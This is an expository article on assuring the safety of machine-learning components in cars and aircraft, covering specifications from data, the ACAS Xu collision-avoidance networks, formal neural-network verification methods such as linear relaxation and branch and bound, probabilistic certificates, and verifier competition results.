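# Verifying the safety of machine-learning components with proofs, tests and measurements of data

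## What must be shown about a machine-learning component, and by what means

A machine-learning component is a part of a larger system that contains at least one model trained on data, and the processing before and after it. Such components find pedestrians in camera images, keep experimental aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway and recommend turns that keep two aircraft apart. A learning algorithm derives their behaviour from examples, without anyone writing it out as rules. Where a wrong output could kill someone, the developer must show beforehand that the component is safe enough for its job, and reading the program is not enough to show this.

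Engineers draw on three kinds of evidence. Static verification establishes a property by analysing the model or its code without running it on sample inputs. Dynamic verification gathers evidence by running the model or the whole system, in tests or in operation. Data-centric metrics measure properties of the training or test data, such as how much of the expected operating conditions the data cover. Most of the evidence so far concerns components that developers train in advance and then freeze, for use in vehicles, aircraft and similar machines.

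### What is inside the component

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report meant to inform US aviation rules, defines a trained model as a mathematical formula that results from applying a learning algorithm to data. The component includes the model, the routines that prepare its inputs and process its outputs, and the hardware or software that runs them all. A component with a flawless model is still unsafe if one of these routines crops the input image wrongly.

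In supervised learning, the usual method for these components, each example pairs an input with the correct output, called its label. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until the outputs fit the training data. Developers keep other examples back as test data and use them to estimate how well the finished model will perform on inputs not used in training.

The models in question are mostly neural networks. A network passes a list of numbers through successive layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron in a hidden layer (one between input and output) takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. In the networks that matter most for proofs that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero:

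$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_i x_i + b_i), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

Here $x_i$ holds the values of layer $i$, and training sets the weights $W_i$ and constants $b_i$. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), a paper on proving properties of such networks, uses a toy network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output. The network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which always equals $x$. Showing this requires checking two cases, $x$ positive and $x$ negative. A network with 300 ReLU neurons, each either passing its value on or outputting zero, has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, about $10^{90}$. Many of them can never occur, but nobody can tell which by looking at the weights.

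### Why checking the code is not enough

To assure ordinary software, engineers trace each system requirement to a requirement on the program, and then to specific lines of code. They test every requirement and measure how much of the code the tests exercise. Code that no test reaches points to a missing test or a function nobody asked for.

Code coverage and requirements tracing both work poorly for neural networks. The code that evaluates a network is a short loop of multiplications and additions, which is the same whether the weights encode a good pedestrian detector or nonsense. A single image runs practically all of it, so full coverage after one test provides almost no evidence about behaviour. Tracing is difficult because no line of code and no single weight corresponds to "recognise a child in dark clothing". Agogino and colleagues write that tracing breaks down where general requirements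 give way to data, because engineers cannot readily trace a requirement for a function such as perception to the examples that are supposed to encode it. They add that the usual performance figures for a model do not readily relate to safety objectives either.

The old methods still apply to everything around the model. The input and output routines are ordinary software, and so is the translation of the finished network into code for the aircraft's or car's computer. But *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, describes a mismatch between aviation's document-heavy process, with its fixed phases, and model development, in which people train a model, look at its errors, collect more data and train again.

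### The training data as specification

Training data can hold the requirements that the code does not. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples". Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, had already described the data as encoding the requirements that developers want the model to embody.

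A set of training examples specifies the correct output only for the cases it contains, whereas a written rule also covers cases that nobody listed. As the National Academies committee points out, a specification made of examples is always incomplete, because no developer can collect every camera image combined with every possible laser scan. For an input that lies between two training examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, which is that the output should lie between their labels. Some learning algorithms do not behave that way.

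A set of examples can also specify things that nobody intended. One image classifier for bears and dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence for "bear". It fitted its examples, and a larger test set drawn from the same snowy photographs would not have exposed the problem. The labels may also be wrong. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, cite a medical case in which the same model made 30% fewer errors once three retinal specialists settled each label by discussion instead of majority vote. Improving the labels in this way is like correcting the specification in a conventional project.

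Leaving requirements implicit in the data causes the most trouble for rare events. Hawkins and colleagues grant that this practice is part of machine learning's appeal, since developers don't have to define a pedestrian, for example. But accidents are rare, so the data contain few of them, and the developer must still show control of the risk against concrete requirements. The National Academies committee concludes that developers need to deliberately specify how many examples the data must contain and along which dimensions they must vary. It also finds that the tools for doing so are lacking.

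Such a specification must state the conditions in which the component is designed to work, called its operational design domain (ODD). *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives the developers' complete safety argument for SMIRK, a demonstration system for pedestrian emergency braking that exists only in a simulator. Its very narrow ODD covers single-lane asphalt roads in open country, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The developers chose these ideal conditions so that they could finish the argument.

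### From a hazard to a requirement on the component

A hazard is a condition of the whole system that can lead to harm. A safety requirement states what the system, or a part of it, must do to keep the risk from that hazard acceptable. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers cannot measure risk directly on a neural network, so they have to translate safety requirements into properties they can measure, as they did for SMIRK.

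At the level of the car, SMIRK must brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. It can fail by missing a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It can also fail by braking for a "ghost", such as a traffic cone that the detector has classified as a person. This can kill too, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

The developers derived two requirements for the pedestrian recognition component from these two hazards. It must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar's estimate of the time to collision falls below four seconds, and it must reject inputs that do not resemble the training data. To meet the second requirement, the component contains a runtime monitor as well as a detector. The monitor is a separate function that signals when the detector's output should not be trusted. In SMIRK, it combines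 hand-written rules (for example, pedestrians cannot be in mid-air) with a second trained model that flags unfamiliar images.

Then come the numbers. Among them:

- within 80 metres, the component identifies pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%;
- within 50 metres, it misses no more than 7% of them;
- within 80 metres, false detections stay at or below 0.1% per image;
- in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses no pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image.

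The 80-metre range has a physical basis, since a car travelling at 70 km/h covers about 78 metres in four seconds. The percentages are less well justified. The developers adapted them from earlier papers and from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance, rather than deriving them from a tolerable number of deaths, and then checked in simulation that the system worked with them.

The figures also do not follow from one another. If the detector missed 7% of pedestrians at random, independently from image to image, only about 96% of five-image sequences would contain at most one miss. Reaching the required 99% would take a miss rate of about 3.3%. Real misses are not independent, because a pedestrian who is hard to make out in one image is usually hard to make out a tenth of a second later. The per-image rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the system overlooks a pedestrian until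 it is too late to brake, which is the event that matters. Some errors are also more harmful than others. As Hawkins and colleagues remark, reading a 40 mph sign as 30 does less harm than reading it as 70, but accuracy counts each as one mistake.

### What each kind of evidence can deliver

SMIRK's requirements are of different kinds and need different evidence. One sets a maximum miss rate ("no more than 7% missed"), and another must hold in every case ("irrespective of pose"). A third requires the data to include pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, but does not specify how the model must behave.

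| Kind of evidence | Question it answers | Assumptions | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static verification | Does a stated property hold for every input in a stated set? | Someone can write the property and the set of inputs as mathematics; the set matches the inputs that occur in use | Yes or no over the whole set, often with a counterexample for "no"; sometimes no answer in the time available |
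| Dynamic verification | How often does the component fail under given conditions? | The test conditions resemble real use; someone can tell a right output from a wrong one | A failure rate with a confidence level, or a list of failures |
| Data-centric metrics | Do the data include the conditions of the ODD, in suitable proportions? | The chosen conditions are the ones that affect the model; the labels are correct | A measure of the data, such as the share of combinations of conditions they contain |

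The evidence in the table depends heavily on the assumptions behind it. A proof that covers the wrong set of inputs is worthless even if the mathematics is sound, and the University of York's *Verification of the learned model* warns that engineers find it hard both to state their assumptions about the environment and to check them. Test results depend on using the test data in place of the true distribution of inputs in future use, which, as Agogino and colleagues explain, nobody knows. Good coverage of the ODD also does not guarantee a good model.

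Developers often cannot choose freely between proof and testing. Proving that a detector finds every pedestrian would require a mathematical definition of the images that contain a pedestrian, and nobody has one. The National Academies committee makes the same point about cars, and adds that proof methods do not scale to large vision networks, so verification has to rely on testing. SMIRK's developers relied on testing for the same reason. Proof has advanced furthest for components with few inputs, each with a physical meaning.

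### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard example of that kind comes from aviation. Large airliners carry TCAS, which warns pilots of nearby traffic and tells them how to avoid it. Its designated successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). One version, ACAS Xa, tells the pilots of large aircraft to climb or descend. Another, ACAS Xu, advises unmanned aircraft to turn.

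The designers of ACAS X modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to various next states with known probabilities. They then computed a table of scores for every advisory in every state on a fine grid. According to Christensen and colleagues, the horizontal table for ACAS Xu exceeds 2 GB even after the designers thinned it by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in compressed form.

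Katz and colleagues describe the early prototype that most later work on proofs has used. It consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers, and together they need less than 3 MB. Each network has five inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, the "intruder";
- the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading;
- the intruder's heading, also relative to the aircraft's own;
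- the aircraft's own speed;
- the intruder's speed.

Two further quantities, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation and the previous advisory, determine which of the 45 networks runs. That network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. This prototype selects the advisory with the lowest score.

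Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider that insufficient for the networks, because the inputs vary continuously and a network can give a wrong advisory for an input that lies between any two simulated ones.

Much of the newer research uses two simplified versions of ACAS X, HorizontalCAS (HCAS) and VerticalCAS (VCAS). Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) released them as open source in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* because parts of the real ACAS X were still under development and not public. HCAS has 40 small networks with three inputs and the same five advisories, and it holds both aircraft's speeds constant. VCAS has nine networks and nine advisories to climb, descend or refrain from either. Both systems issue the advisory with the highest score. They are meant to prevent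 near mid-air collisions, which for VCAS means separation of less than 100 feet vertically and less than 500 feet horizontally.

Results about "HCAS" or "VCAS" do not automatically carry over from one paper to the next, since the networks differ. Julian and Kochenderfer gave their VCAS networks three inputs and five hidden layers of 25 neurons. Christensen and colleagues kept a fourth input, the intruder's vertical speed, and tried many layer sizes. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) examines VCAS networks with six layers of 45 neurons and reports an unsafe case in which the network advised a steeper descent after an advisory to climb. The full specifications of the real systems, ACAS Xa and Xu, also have state spaces up to four orders of magnitude larger than the HCAS and VCAS tables.

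These collision-avoidance networks are unusual in machine learning because the advisory table is an exact specification. Christensen and colleagues can therefore require the component to agree with the table at every grid point. No such table exists for detecting pedestrians. Even with a table, the percentage of matching advisories does not establish safety. The HCAS networks of Julian and Kochenderfer gave the table's advisory 97.9% of the time. Over the roughly 2.15 million grid points that the 40 networks represent, that would leave about 45,000 encounters with a different advisory. A discrepancy at the boundary between "weak left" and "clear of conflict" may be harmless when the intruder is far away, but a discrepancy at close range may not be.

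A requirement stated as a property is more informative, for instance that the network outputs "strong right" whenever the intruder is near and approaching from the left. Julian and Kochenderfer still regard such properties as sanity checks, because each concerns a single advisory, whereas a collision results from a sequence of advisories and how both aircraft move between them.

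## How a property of a neural network is proved

Before anyone can prove that a collision-avoidance network advises "strong right" whenever an intruder is near and approaching from the left, someone has to express "near" and "from the left" in numbers. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, give the general form of such a property. It consists of a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of acceptable outputs, and the network $f$ has the property if, for every input $x$,

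$$x \in X \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in Y.$$

Katz and colleagues wrote the "strong right" property in this form for one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. That network runs when the aircraft have already lost vertical separation and the previous advisory was "clear of conflict". Distances are in feet, speeds in feet per second, and angles in radians, measured anticlockwise:

$$X:\quad 250 \le \rho \le 400,\quad 0.2 \le \theta \le 0.4,\quad -\pi \le \psi \le -\pi + 0.005,\quad 100 \le v_{\text{own}} \le 400,\quad 0 \le v_{\text{int}} \le 400$$

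$$Y:\quad y_{\text{strong right}} \le y_j \ \text{ for every other advisory } j$$

Here $\rho$ is the distance to the intruder, $\theta$ its direction and $\psi$ its relative heading, and the network recommends the action with the lowest score. The numerical ranges cover far fewer situations than the English sentence does. The range for $\psi$ is about 0.3 degrees wide, so the intruder must be flying in almost exactly the opposite direction to the aircraft. If its heading is one degree off, it lies outside $X$ and a proof does not apply to it.

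The other common kind of property is local robustness, which means that the output stays correct for every input within a small distance of a given input $x_0$. For a classifier that should give $x_0$ the label $i^*$,

$$X = \{x : \lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon\}, \qquad Y = \{y : y_{i^*} > y_j \text{ for all } j \ne i^*\}.$$

The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest change in any single input. For an image, $X$ therefore contains every picture in which no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$. Engineers can specify this set without defining what a pedestrian is, which makes it attractive for vision networks. But the guarantee holds only around one test sample, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023). Katz and colleagues also tried a global version, which compares all pairs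 of nearby inputs at once. It requires two copies of the network, with twice as many ReLUs, and they could prove it only for small networks.

A verifier is a program that takes $f$, $X$ and $Y$ and looks for a counterexample, meaning an input in $X$ whose output lies outside $Y$. It returns a counterexample, a proof that none exists, or no answer. A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier, given enough time, always proves the property or finds a counterexample. A verifier used for safety evidence must be sound, but many useful ones give up completeness to run faster.

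### Bounding the output

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is enough to show how the methods differ. Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

The claim that $y \le 1.5$ is true because $y$ is the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which never exceeds 1. A verifier has to prove the claim from the weights alone.

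The method that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic, which calculates a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, layer by layer. To find the upper bound of a weighted sum, it takes the upper end of every input with a positive weight and the lower end of every input with a negative one. In the example, $x_1 - x_2$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, and so does $x_2 - x_1$. ReLU turns both intervals into $[0, 1]$, and adding them gives $0 \le y \le 2$. Since 2 is more than 1.5, the method can't determine whether $y$ ever exceeds 1.5.

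The interval $[0, 2]$ is too wide because the method treats the two neurons as independent. They cannot both equal 1, since $h_1 = 1$ only if $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and $h_2 = 1$ only if $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$. The interval is an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every output the network can produce and some that it cannot. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) explains that this makes the method sound, because whatever holds for the larger set also holds for the real one. It also makes false alarms possible, such as the "violation" at $y = 2$.

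Linear relaxation removes this false alarm. Researchers call a ReLU unstable if its input $z$ can be either positive or negative within $X$. A ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout $X$ needs no approximation. For an unstable ReLU with $z$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives the usual pair of straight lines:

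$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the bent ReLU graph. On $[-1, 1]$ it is $(z+1)/2$, so

$$y \;\le\; \frac{x_1 - x_2 + 1}{2} + \frac{x_2 - x_1 + 1}{2} \;=\; 1.$$

This proves the claim. The inputs cancel because the method carries formulas in $x_1$ and $x_2$ through the network, whereas interval arithmetic carries only numbers.

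The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line can be chosen freely, but a poor choice gives a loose bound. With $\alpha = 0$ for both neurons, the lower bound on $y$ is 0, which is exact. With $\alpha = 1$ for $h_1$ and 0 for $h_2$, the bound is $x_1 - x_2$, which can be as low as $-1$. The best slopes are rarely obvious in a large network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the techniques of current tools. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, tunes its bounds by gradient ascent, a step-by-step numerical search much like the one that trains a network.

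Linear relaxation gave the exact maximum here only because of the particular weights. Suppose the second neuron were $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and the claim were $y \le 1.2$. The true maximum is still 1, but the two upper lines now add up to $x_1 + \tfrac12$, which reaches 1.5, so the method can neither prove nor refute the claim.

### Carrying whole sets through the layers

Interval arithmetic is the simplest form of abstract interpretation, a theory that Cousot and Cousot introduced in the late 1970s for analysing ordinary programs. An analyser replaces the exact set of values a program can reach with a simpler shape that encloses it, and calculates with that. Aviation already uses such tools. Urban and Miné describe one called Astrée, which checks C programs of a few million lines for run-time errors and raises very few false alarms.

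For neural networks a popular shape is the zonotope, a symmetric body with flat sides. It has a centre $c$ and directions $r_i$, and contains all points

$$c + r_1 a_1 + r_2 a_2 + \dots + r_k a_k, \qquad -1 \le a_i \le 1.$$

Variables that share a symbol $a_i$ stay linked. In the first example network, $x_1 = 0.5 + 0.5a_1$ and $x_2 = 0.5 + 0.5a_2$. On $[-1, 1]$ the output of a ReLU always lies between $z/2$ and $z/2 + 1/2$, and a zonotope can express this by adding a fresh symbol for each neuron:

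$$h_1 = 0.25 + 0.25a_1 - 0.25a_2 + 0.25a_3, \qquad h_2 = 0.25 - 0.25a_1 + 0.25a_2 + 0.25a_4.$$

In the sum, $a_1$ and $a_2$ cancel and $y = 0.5 + 0.25a_3 + 0.25a_4$ remains, which lies between 0 and 1.

Zonotopes have to be symmetric, so they cannot exactly represent what a ReLU does to a set. For example, the ReLU in $h_1$ treats the triangular part of the unit square where $x_1 \ge x_2$ differently from the rest. Star sets remove the restriction by allowing any linear inequalities among the symbols, so an analyser can cut a set in two by adding one inequality to each half. If it cuts at every unstable neuron, the result is exact. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) describes this for polytopes (bodies bounded by flat faces). The reachable outputs form a union of polytopes, and the analyser can check whether all of them lie inside $Y$ by solving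 a few linear programs (problems of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints). The number of polytopes can double at each neuron.

Among the competition tools, PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes, while nnenum and NNV use star sets. NNV starts with coarse over-approximations. If those fail, it computes the exact set where it can.

### Exact solving

Another route to an exact answer is to hand the whole network to a general solver. In mixed-integer programming, some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input between $l$ and $u$, a variable $b$ that can only be 0 or 1 records whether the neuron is active:

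$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le u\,b, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - b).$$

If $b = 1$, these inequalities force $h = z$. If $b = 0$, they force $h = 0$ and $z \le 0$. The encoding is closely related to linear relaxation. If $b$ may take any value between 0 and 1, the last two inequalities combine into the upper line $u(z-l)/(u-l)$. The extra precision and the extra computation therefore both come entirely from restricting $b$ to 0 or 1.

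Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine a logical search over yes-or-no choices with a procedure for arithmetic. A naive encoding makes the solver treat every combination of active and inactive neurons as a separate linear problem. In 2017 Katz and colleagues avoided much of this with Reluplex, which extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for linear programs. Reluplex stores two variables for each neuron, its value $z$ before the ReLU and its value $h$ after it, and at first lets them be inconsistent. It then repeatedly corrects a variable that is out of bounds or a pair that violates $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$. Each correction may upset other variables, which Reluplex then corrects in turn. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after correcting the same pair five times. Often only about a tenth of the ReLUs had to be split.

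Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with existing solvers on eight simple queries about two ACAS Xu networks, with a four-hour limit. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. Every query had a solution, so the comparison tested the solvers' ability to find solutions, not to prove that none exists. Proofs could take much longer. Around one input point, Reluplex proved local robustness in 6 seconds for $\epsilon = 0.01$ but needed about four hours for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

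The Reluplex procedure is sound and complete for exact real numbers. Its implementation used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, and its developers left full soundness under rounding to future work.

### Why the worst case is exponential

Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for it would yield fast methods for a huge family of hard search problems. Their argument turns logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which is true if at least one of three conditions holds, and the question is whether all the clauses can be true together. If the conditions $q_1, q_2, q_3$ of a clause are each 0 or 1, one ReLU evaluates it:

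$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3)$$

This equals 1 if any condition holds and 0 if none does. The sum over $n$ clauses is $n$ exactly when all of them are true. Further ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach $n$ would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and no known algorithm does that. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired some flaws in the proof and showed that even networks with one hidden layer and one output are hard to verify in this sense.

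The difficulty of verification depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of neurons. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each. In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) give the number of regions as on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$, for $d$ inputs and $\ell - 1$ hidden layers of at most $n$ neurons. They proved that checking every region is essentially the best possible general method, provided that 3-SAT takes exponential time, as most theorists believe. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers of about 50 neurons, which gives $50^{30}$, or roughly $10^{51}$, regions. That is far fewer than the $2^{300}$ combinations of active and inactive neurons, but still too many to enumerate. For a camera image, $d$ is in the thousands or higher.

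These results concern the hardest networks and properties of a given size. Within a small $X$, most ReLUs may never switch between active and inactive, and practical verifiers depend on this.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound is now the usual way to combine fast bounds with exact answers. The tool first bounds the output over all of $X$. If that proves the property, it stops. Otherwise it picks an unstable ReLU, splits the problem into a part where $z \ge 0$ and a part where $z \le 0$, and bounds each part. The chosen ReLU is linear in each part, and the new inequality often tightens the bounds on other neurons. The tool keeps splitting until it has proved every part or found a counterexample.

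One split is enough to prove $y \le 1$ in the first example network, even without linear relaxation. If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$ and $h_2 = 0$, so $y = x_1 - x_2 \le 1$. If $x_1 \le x_2$, then $y = x_2 - x_1 \le 1$.

The altered network, with $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and the claim $y \le 1.2$, takes more work:

- If $x_1 \le x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$, and the linear bound on $h_2$ gives $y \le (x_1 + x_2)/2 \le 1$. This part needs no further split.
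- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_1 = x_1 - x_2$, and the same bound on $h_2$ gives $y \le (3x_1 - x_2)/2$. That can still reach 1.5, so the tool splits again on $h_2$.
  - If $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, then $y = 2x_1 - 1 \le 1$.
  - If $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$, then $y = x_1 - x_2 \le 1$.

The proof has three final cases instead of the four combinations that two neurons allow. In a network with hundreds of neurons, whether a proof finishes depends on reducing the number of cases in this way.

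Early branch-and-bound tools solved a linear program for every part, which was slow. Linear bounds alone are much faster to compute, especially on graphics processors (GPUs), but at first they could not fully account for the inequalities that the splits add. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) solved this by giving each split an adjustable parameter, β, inside the bound calculation and optimising it together with the bounds. This method ran up to a thousand times faster than branch and bound with linear programs, and it is at the core of α,β-CROWN. NeuralSAT, the runner-up in the 2025 competition, adds conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers that derives new constraints from contradictions in the search. PyRAT splits the input ranges when the problem is small and the neurons when it is large.

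### Choosing where to split

A bad first split can force the tool to repeat the same work in both halves. Most tools choose the neuron to split with a quick score based on its current bounds. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that spends more computation on the choice. Near the top of the search, it tries splitting each neuron on a shortlist, follows each split for two levels and counts how many other neurons it settles. A split that settles $a$ neurons in one half and $b$ in the other scores $ab/(a+b+1)$. Settling nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores about 0.8, while settling five in each scores about 2.3, so the method favours splits that simplify both halves.

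Davis and colleagues report that lookahead solved up to 57% more instances, where an instance is one property of one network. That figure comes from one set of 235 instances, of which Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, solved 47 with lookahead and 30 without. Even with lookahead, four-fifths of the set remained unsolved. Marabou solved the 47 with a lookahead depth of five, but only 36 with a depth of four or six. On its other tests, the number of solved instances rose by at most about 15% and occasionally fell by a few. With lookahead, α,β-CROWN solved one more instance on each of two networks and no more on the other four, though it was 15% to 24% faster on instances that needed branch and bound. Lookahead may have helped it less because its standard rule already tries out splits one level deep.

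Lookahead pays off on hard problems. It cut one from 538 seconds to 66, but lengthened an easy one from 0.2 seconds to 2.5.

*Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026) uses the same trial splits to collect facts. The method sets each unstable ReLU to active and then to inactive, and quickly recomputes the bounds each time. If one setting is impossible, the ReLU must have the other setting throughout the problem. If a setting forces another neuron into one state, the tool records an implication, such as "if $h_1$ is active, $h_2$ is inactive" in the first example network. A logic solver can then discard any part of the search that contradicts the recorded facts, using very little computation. With this addition, Marabou and α,β-CROWN proved up to 34% more properties.

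### Certificates that hold with a stated probability

The largest vision networks are still beyond these methods. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, studied segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" to every pixel of an image, and settled for a weaker guarantee. A proof encloses the outputs for all inputs in $X$ in a set $R$. A probabilistic certificate assumes that inputs come from $X$ according to some distribution $W$, and guarantees only that

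$$\Pr_{x \sim W}\big[f(x) \in R\big] \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

Hashemi and colleagues base their certificates on conformal prediction, a statistical method that treats the network as a black box. The analyst draws sample inputs from $W$, runs the network on each and scores each output by how far it is from a reference value. One of the highest scores becomes the threshold for future outputs. Hashemi and colleagues used 8,000 samples and took the second-highest score. This gives 99.7% confidence that at least 99.9% of new outputs from the same distribution will stay within the threshold. On average, eight of the 8,000 scores should fall in the top 0.1% of all possible scores. The threshold is too low only if at most one does, which has a probability of about $9e^{-8}$, or 0.3%.

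This procedure would typically produce a threshold near 0.98 for the first example network, with both inputs uniformly random and $y$ as the score. The certificate "$y \le 0.98$" would hold for a new random input with the promised probability. It is false as a statement about all inputs, because $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$ give $y = 1$, and a complete verifier would find a counterexample. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) makes the general point that a conformal set contains a future sample with the promised probability but need not be close to the full set of reachable outputs.

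In return, the method scales to large networks and images. For a street-scene network with 12.5 million parameters and images of 720 by 960 pixels, a certificate took 18 minutes on average. It covers random changes to a given image, such as darkening some pixels by random amounts. The certificate is useful evidence that the network tolerates sensor noise, provided that $W$ resembles the real noise, but weak evidence that it can withstand an attacker, who would look for the inputs that the certificate leaves out.

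Some methods mix the two approaches. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses samples to estimate tighter ranges for the neurons and then applies linear relaxation. The bounds hold for at least a chosen fraction of $X$, at a chosen confidence. NNV offers both star sets and conformal prediction, so a positive result may be a proof or a probabilistic certificate, depending on the method the user selected.

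A proof can also bound a probability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, search for regions of the input space that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then use the probabilities of these regions to compute a guaranteed range for the probability that the output is safe. The range has no sampling error, but it holds only for the assumed input distribution. With uniformly random inputs, the first example network satisfies $y \le 0.5$ with probability exactly three quarters. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ usually lie far apart in real use, the true probability could be close to zero.

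## What proof tools have verified and where they fail

Every year since 2020, developers of verifiers have compared their tools in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run all tools on rented machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each instance. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for "unknown". It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a counterexample that the organisers can replay.

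In 2025 the organisers ranked seven tools on 16 regular benchmarks, each a set of related instances. According to Kaulen and colleagues, α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of the 2,699 instances. SobolBox gave 55 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT gave five. SobolBox samples the network and searches for extreme outputs, so it reports a property as proved when it has only failed to find a violation. Its developer describes such results as "high-confidence but unsound".

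The organisers presented the next results in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) covers 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN won again, and Vibecheck came a close second with no wrong answers. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

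| Tool | Solved, 2025 | Wrong or unsupported, 2025 | Solved, 2026 | Wrong or unsupported, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 2 | 1,776 | 1 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 1,378 | 58 |
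| SobolBox | 1,439 | 55 | 559 | 2 |

These totals make verification look easier than it is. In each year, 1,080 of the instances came from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds without splitting, solved 46% of the 2026 instances. The team behind α,β-CROWN also proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, and developers may tune their tools for each benchmark.

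### What the solved instances contain

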